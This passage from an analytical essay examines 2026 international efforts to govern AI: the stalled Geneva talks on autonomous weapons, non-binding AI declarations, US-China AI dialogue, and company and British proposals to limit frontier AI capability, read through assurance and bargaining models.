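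The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Its Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol, while the United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement (The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026). Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). The table tracks the decision's central sentence through the week (based on Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

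| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly codifying existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
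| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument |

Løvold works for Lex International Fund, which campaigns for a treaty. Some of Løvold's details come from corridor talk, including a report that Russia's head of delegation said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. But the news agencies agree with Løvold on the outcome.

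Members will work on an instrument until 2028, then decide, again by consensus, whether to make it binding. Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward". They have a point, since the old mandate covered only the elements of an instrument. But the states that wanted a treaty gave up every part of the chair's proposal that would have committed the others to negotiating one. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they had feared leaving with nothing.

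The 98 states are 77 percent of the membership, which would have been enough for a two-thirds vote if the members had allowed one. Their support was probably weaker than it looks, because some were only open to a treaty and many have no advanced weapons programme to give up. Russia's veto also made other states' opposition less visible. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules too.

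### Fear of cheating, military advantage or no need for new law

In public, the objectors mainly argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. That law already requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to call off attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. Supporters of a treaty reply that the drafters of existing law did not have automated targeting in mind. A commander who releases a drone to search for targets for several hours does not know in advance which attacks it will make, so he or she cannot judge whether each one is lawful.

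Objectors who believed only that existing law was enough could have accepted Friday afternoon's draft, under which states would mostly have codified that law, adding further rules "where appropriate". States that already follow the law would give up little by restating it. Russia rejected this draft and several weaker ones, which suggests that it had another reason. It may have worried that a clearer standard would make its conduct in Ukraine easier to condemn, but in that case its real objection was to being constrained.

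American fear of cheating goes back further. Breaking Defense (2023) summarised the Biden administration's position that year as a fear that a treaty would hobble the countries that complied with it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, made a similar point about military AI in general in February 2026. Although he was strictly describing an assurance problem, according to BTW Media he called it a "prisoner's dilemma" in which countries support responsible use in theory but fear a disadvantage if adversaries ignore the rules.

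A government with this fear could propose a treaty that requires inspections and takes effect only after its rivals ratify it. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty provides for inspections and cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. In Geneva, the United States instead proposed optional guidelines, which would do nothing to stop a rival from cheating. The September cuts also removed traceability, which investigators would need to prove a violation.

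Inspections may be nearly unworkable for autonomous weapons. A software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one, and an inspector who saw the software might learn how to defeat the drone. A government that considered inspections unworkable would see no point in asking for them and would have good reason not to sign a treaty. It would have less reason to refuse to negotiate, since negotiating binds nobody and every member would have kept its veto over the result.

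Some states fear disarming alone. Most countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out. By early 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, had left because of the Russian threat, after each had kept the ban for more than a decade. They behaved as the assurance explanation predicts, accepting a limit while they felt safe and dropping it when a neighbour outside the treaty became more dangerous.

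If the governments blocking talks on autonomous weapons were free-riders, they would let others make rules and stay out, as Russia and the United States did with mines. They seem to expect that they would lose even from rules they never signed, perhaps because such rules would stigmatise their weapons or discourage allies from using them. This inference is modest, because supporters of the rules can still negotiate elsewhere, as several campaign groups now want. Such negotiations would test the supporters too, since those that face an assurance problem will hesitate to give up weapons that Russia keeps.

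The remaining explanation is military advantage, which the objectors hardly hid. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that states must balance humanitarian concerns against defence interests, and called those concerns "very often invented ones", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. A year earlier, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had called for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute instead blamed industry, accusing the blocking states of serving "tech bosses and arms profiteers".

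Remarks like Hegseth's sound indifferent to the people these weapons would hit. The Palestinian delegate told the September meeting that developers test the weapons mainly on people in the global South, including Palestinians, and then market them as "battle-tested". If so, the countries that would give up the weapons are mostly not the ones whose people face them, as in the deadlock game. But the American delegate said at the same meeting that the United States had spent over $385 million in the previous year dealing with leftover and surplus weapons around the world. Nearly all the benefit goes to foreigners, but the spending comes to about a dollar per American and gives up no military advantage, so it is consistent with a small but positive concern weight.

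Military advantage is harder to interpret than coal revenue. A coal mine earns money whatever weapons or policies other countries have, but a government wants an advanced weapon largely because its rivals are armed. It can therefore look like the safe country in the deadlock game while acting mostly out of fear. The Geneva talks are evidence against the view that Russia and the United States wanted a treaty and only doubted each other's compliance, but they do not show whether either country would want these weapons if it trusted the other. Nobody tested the effect of a transfer, because the treaty's supporters offered only weaker wording.

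China's position is hard to classify. Its delegate told the September meeting that it favoured new rules for emerging technologies. Amnesty International had earlier counted it with the United States, Russia and India among countries that prefer national guidelines or existing law, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. In 2022 China proposed banning weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off after launch, a narrow category that few armies would want.

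### Declarations that bind nobody

A country cannot gain much by cheating on a declaration that contains no obligations, so fear of cheating is a poor reason not to sign one. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

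Under the assurance explanation, a rival's commitment should make a reluctant state more willing to join, but China's signature in Paris did not have that effect. This is only a weak test because the signature committed China to very little.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence about AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss policy. The panel has no power to make rules. The Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting no. The American delegate said the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. If uncertainty about the danger were the main obstacle to an agreement, governments should welcome a panel that could reduce it, though they might still reject this one if they distrusted the UN's choice of experts.

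The United States also changed its vote on military AI at the UN, supporting a resolution in 2024 and opposing a similar one the next year, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The second resolution called for little more than a three-day meeting and a summary of it, but the American delegation said it risked being a step towards global governance. Then, at the summit in Spain where Brekelmans spoke, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible military use, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*.

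| Date | Non-binding step | President | American position |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | Biden | Supported |
| September 2024 | Blueprint on military AI, Seoul | Biden | Supported |
| December 2024 | First UN resolution on military AI | Biden | Supported |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | Trump | Refused |
| Late 2025 | Second UN resolution on military AI | Trump | Opposed |
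| February 2026 | Declaration on military AI, Spain | Trump | Refused |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the UN scientific panel | Trump | Opposed |

The American position changed with the government, as Canada's and Australia's did on Kyoto. China's behaviour explains the change less well, because the Biden administration signed the Seoul text even though China, which had supported the one in The Hague, did not support it. Both administrations, however, have opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

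China did not sign in Spain either, although its delegate promised to contribute to the global governance of military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China has put more effort into its own forums. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, Asia Times reported. This could be a bargaining problem, in which China wants an agreement but prefers its own draft.

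### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, the two governments planned to resume talks before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

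Both governments published the results of Xi's visit, and their accounts largely match. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, listed the same two items in *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) and added that the two militaries would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's English report used "AI". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*).

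An incident channel would be useful to two governments whether they wanted to slow down together or planned to race. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. A duty to report accidents would reveal more about governments' intentions, because each side would have to disclose its failures to a rival. Berkowitz notes that the two governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other.

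Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A spoken summary by one side is weaker evidence of an agreement than September's matching statements.

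Bessent spoke on the same Friday that American and Russian delegates in Geneva resisted a mandate to negotiate rules on human control. The two positions are compatible if the word "major" is meant as a limit, because a general can personally order an operation and still let thousands of drones choose their own targets during it. In that case, neither country would have to give up much that it had planned, so their agreement is little evidence of what either would sacrifice for a rival's restraint.

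The same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Trump has described beating China as what counts most in AI, Berkowitz reports. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

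Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators gave a different account, saying Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. They also expected tighter controls, which they thought would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

The chip controls make it harder to believe that Washington's main aim is to reassure Beijing. A country hoping to win would impose them, but so would one that thought its own systems were safer than its rival's, as in Tan's model of the race. The controls could help secure an agreement later if the United States offered to relax them in return for verified Chinese limits. Chips are the most obvious transfer available in AI diplomacy. But Bessent presented chip sales and the military agreement as separate matters, so there is no evidence of how China would respond to such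 an offer. The published outcomes of the two meetings include no limits on either country's AI capabilities and no inspections.

The British think tank Chatham House argues that rivals cannot trust mutual limits on military capabilities, and that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis. Its examples are the nuclear safety rules that followed the Chernobyl accident and the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A crisis could convince Washington and Beijing that the danger was real, though it would not make either more trustworthy. In the race models, each side needs less trust when it thinks the danger is greater. If Chatham House is right about crises, disagreement about the danger is probably as big an obstacle as mistrust.

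### Offers to stop if others do

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

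A company facing an assurance problem would make an offer like this, but so might one with no intention of stopping. Suppose a company would lose 10 by stopping but gain 1 in goodwill by offering to stop if its rivals do. The offer is worthwhile whenever the company thinks its rivals are less than 10 percent likely to accept. Insincere offers therefore become more attractive as agreement looks less likely.

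An action that burdens a company whatever its rivals do would be better evidence of sincerity. Suppose a company loses 2 by letting outside inspectors into its data centres and gains the same goodwill, worth 1. The insincere company would lose at least 1 overall, so it would refuse. A sincere company that gained 8 if everyone stopped would let them in if it thought the chance of an agreement was above one in eight. Accepting inspectors early is therefore good evidence of sincerity, but refusing is weaker evidence of insincerity, because a sincere company may have given up hope of an agreement.

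OpenAI had suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A company could then stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable.

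These objections may well be right. They are also to be expected in a bargaining problem, where each company prefers a measure that suits its own methods. Publishing the figures gave rivals some information, but it was a much smaller concession than pausing or admitting inspectors would be.

A company that wanted to prove it was serious could sign a contract that became binding once named rivals had signed. It could then sign first without risking having to stop alone. An insincere company would have to worry that the others might sign too. Competition law could make such a contract illegal, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back products. In that case, the better test is whether the company lobbies for a law imposing the limit on everyone, including itself.

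On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Burnham has indicated these international principles should come before a British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September.

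Waiting for others is consistent with an assurance problem, but it is also a convenient way to delay a bill. Britain could show that it is not just stalling by passing a law now whose limits would take effect when certain other countries adopted similar ones. Its conduct in Geneva nine days earlier was ambiguous. The EU diplomats counted it among the countries resisting binding rules, but Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that Britain, France and Germany had proposed negotiating an instrument that might or might not be binding.

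The independent checks will be the most informative part of the compact, because countries that would lose from an effective agreement will probably try to remove them while the text is still a draft.
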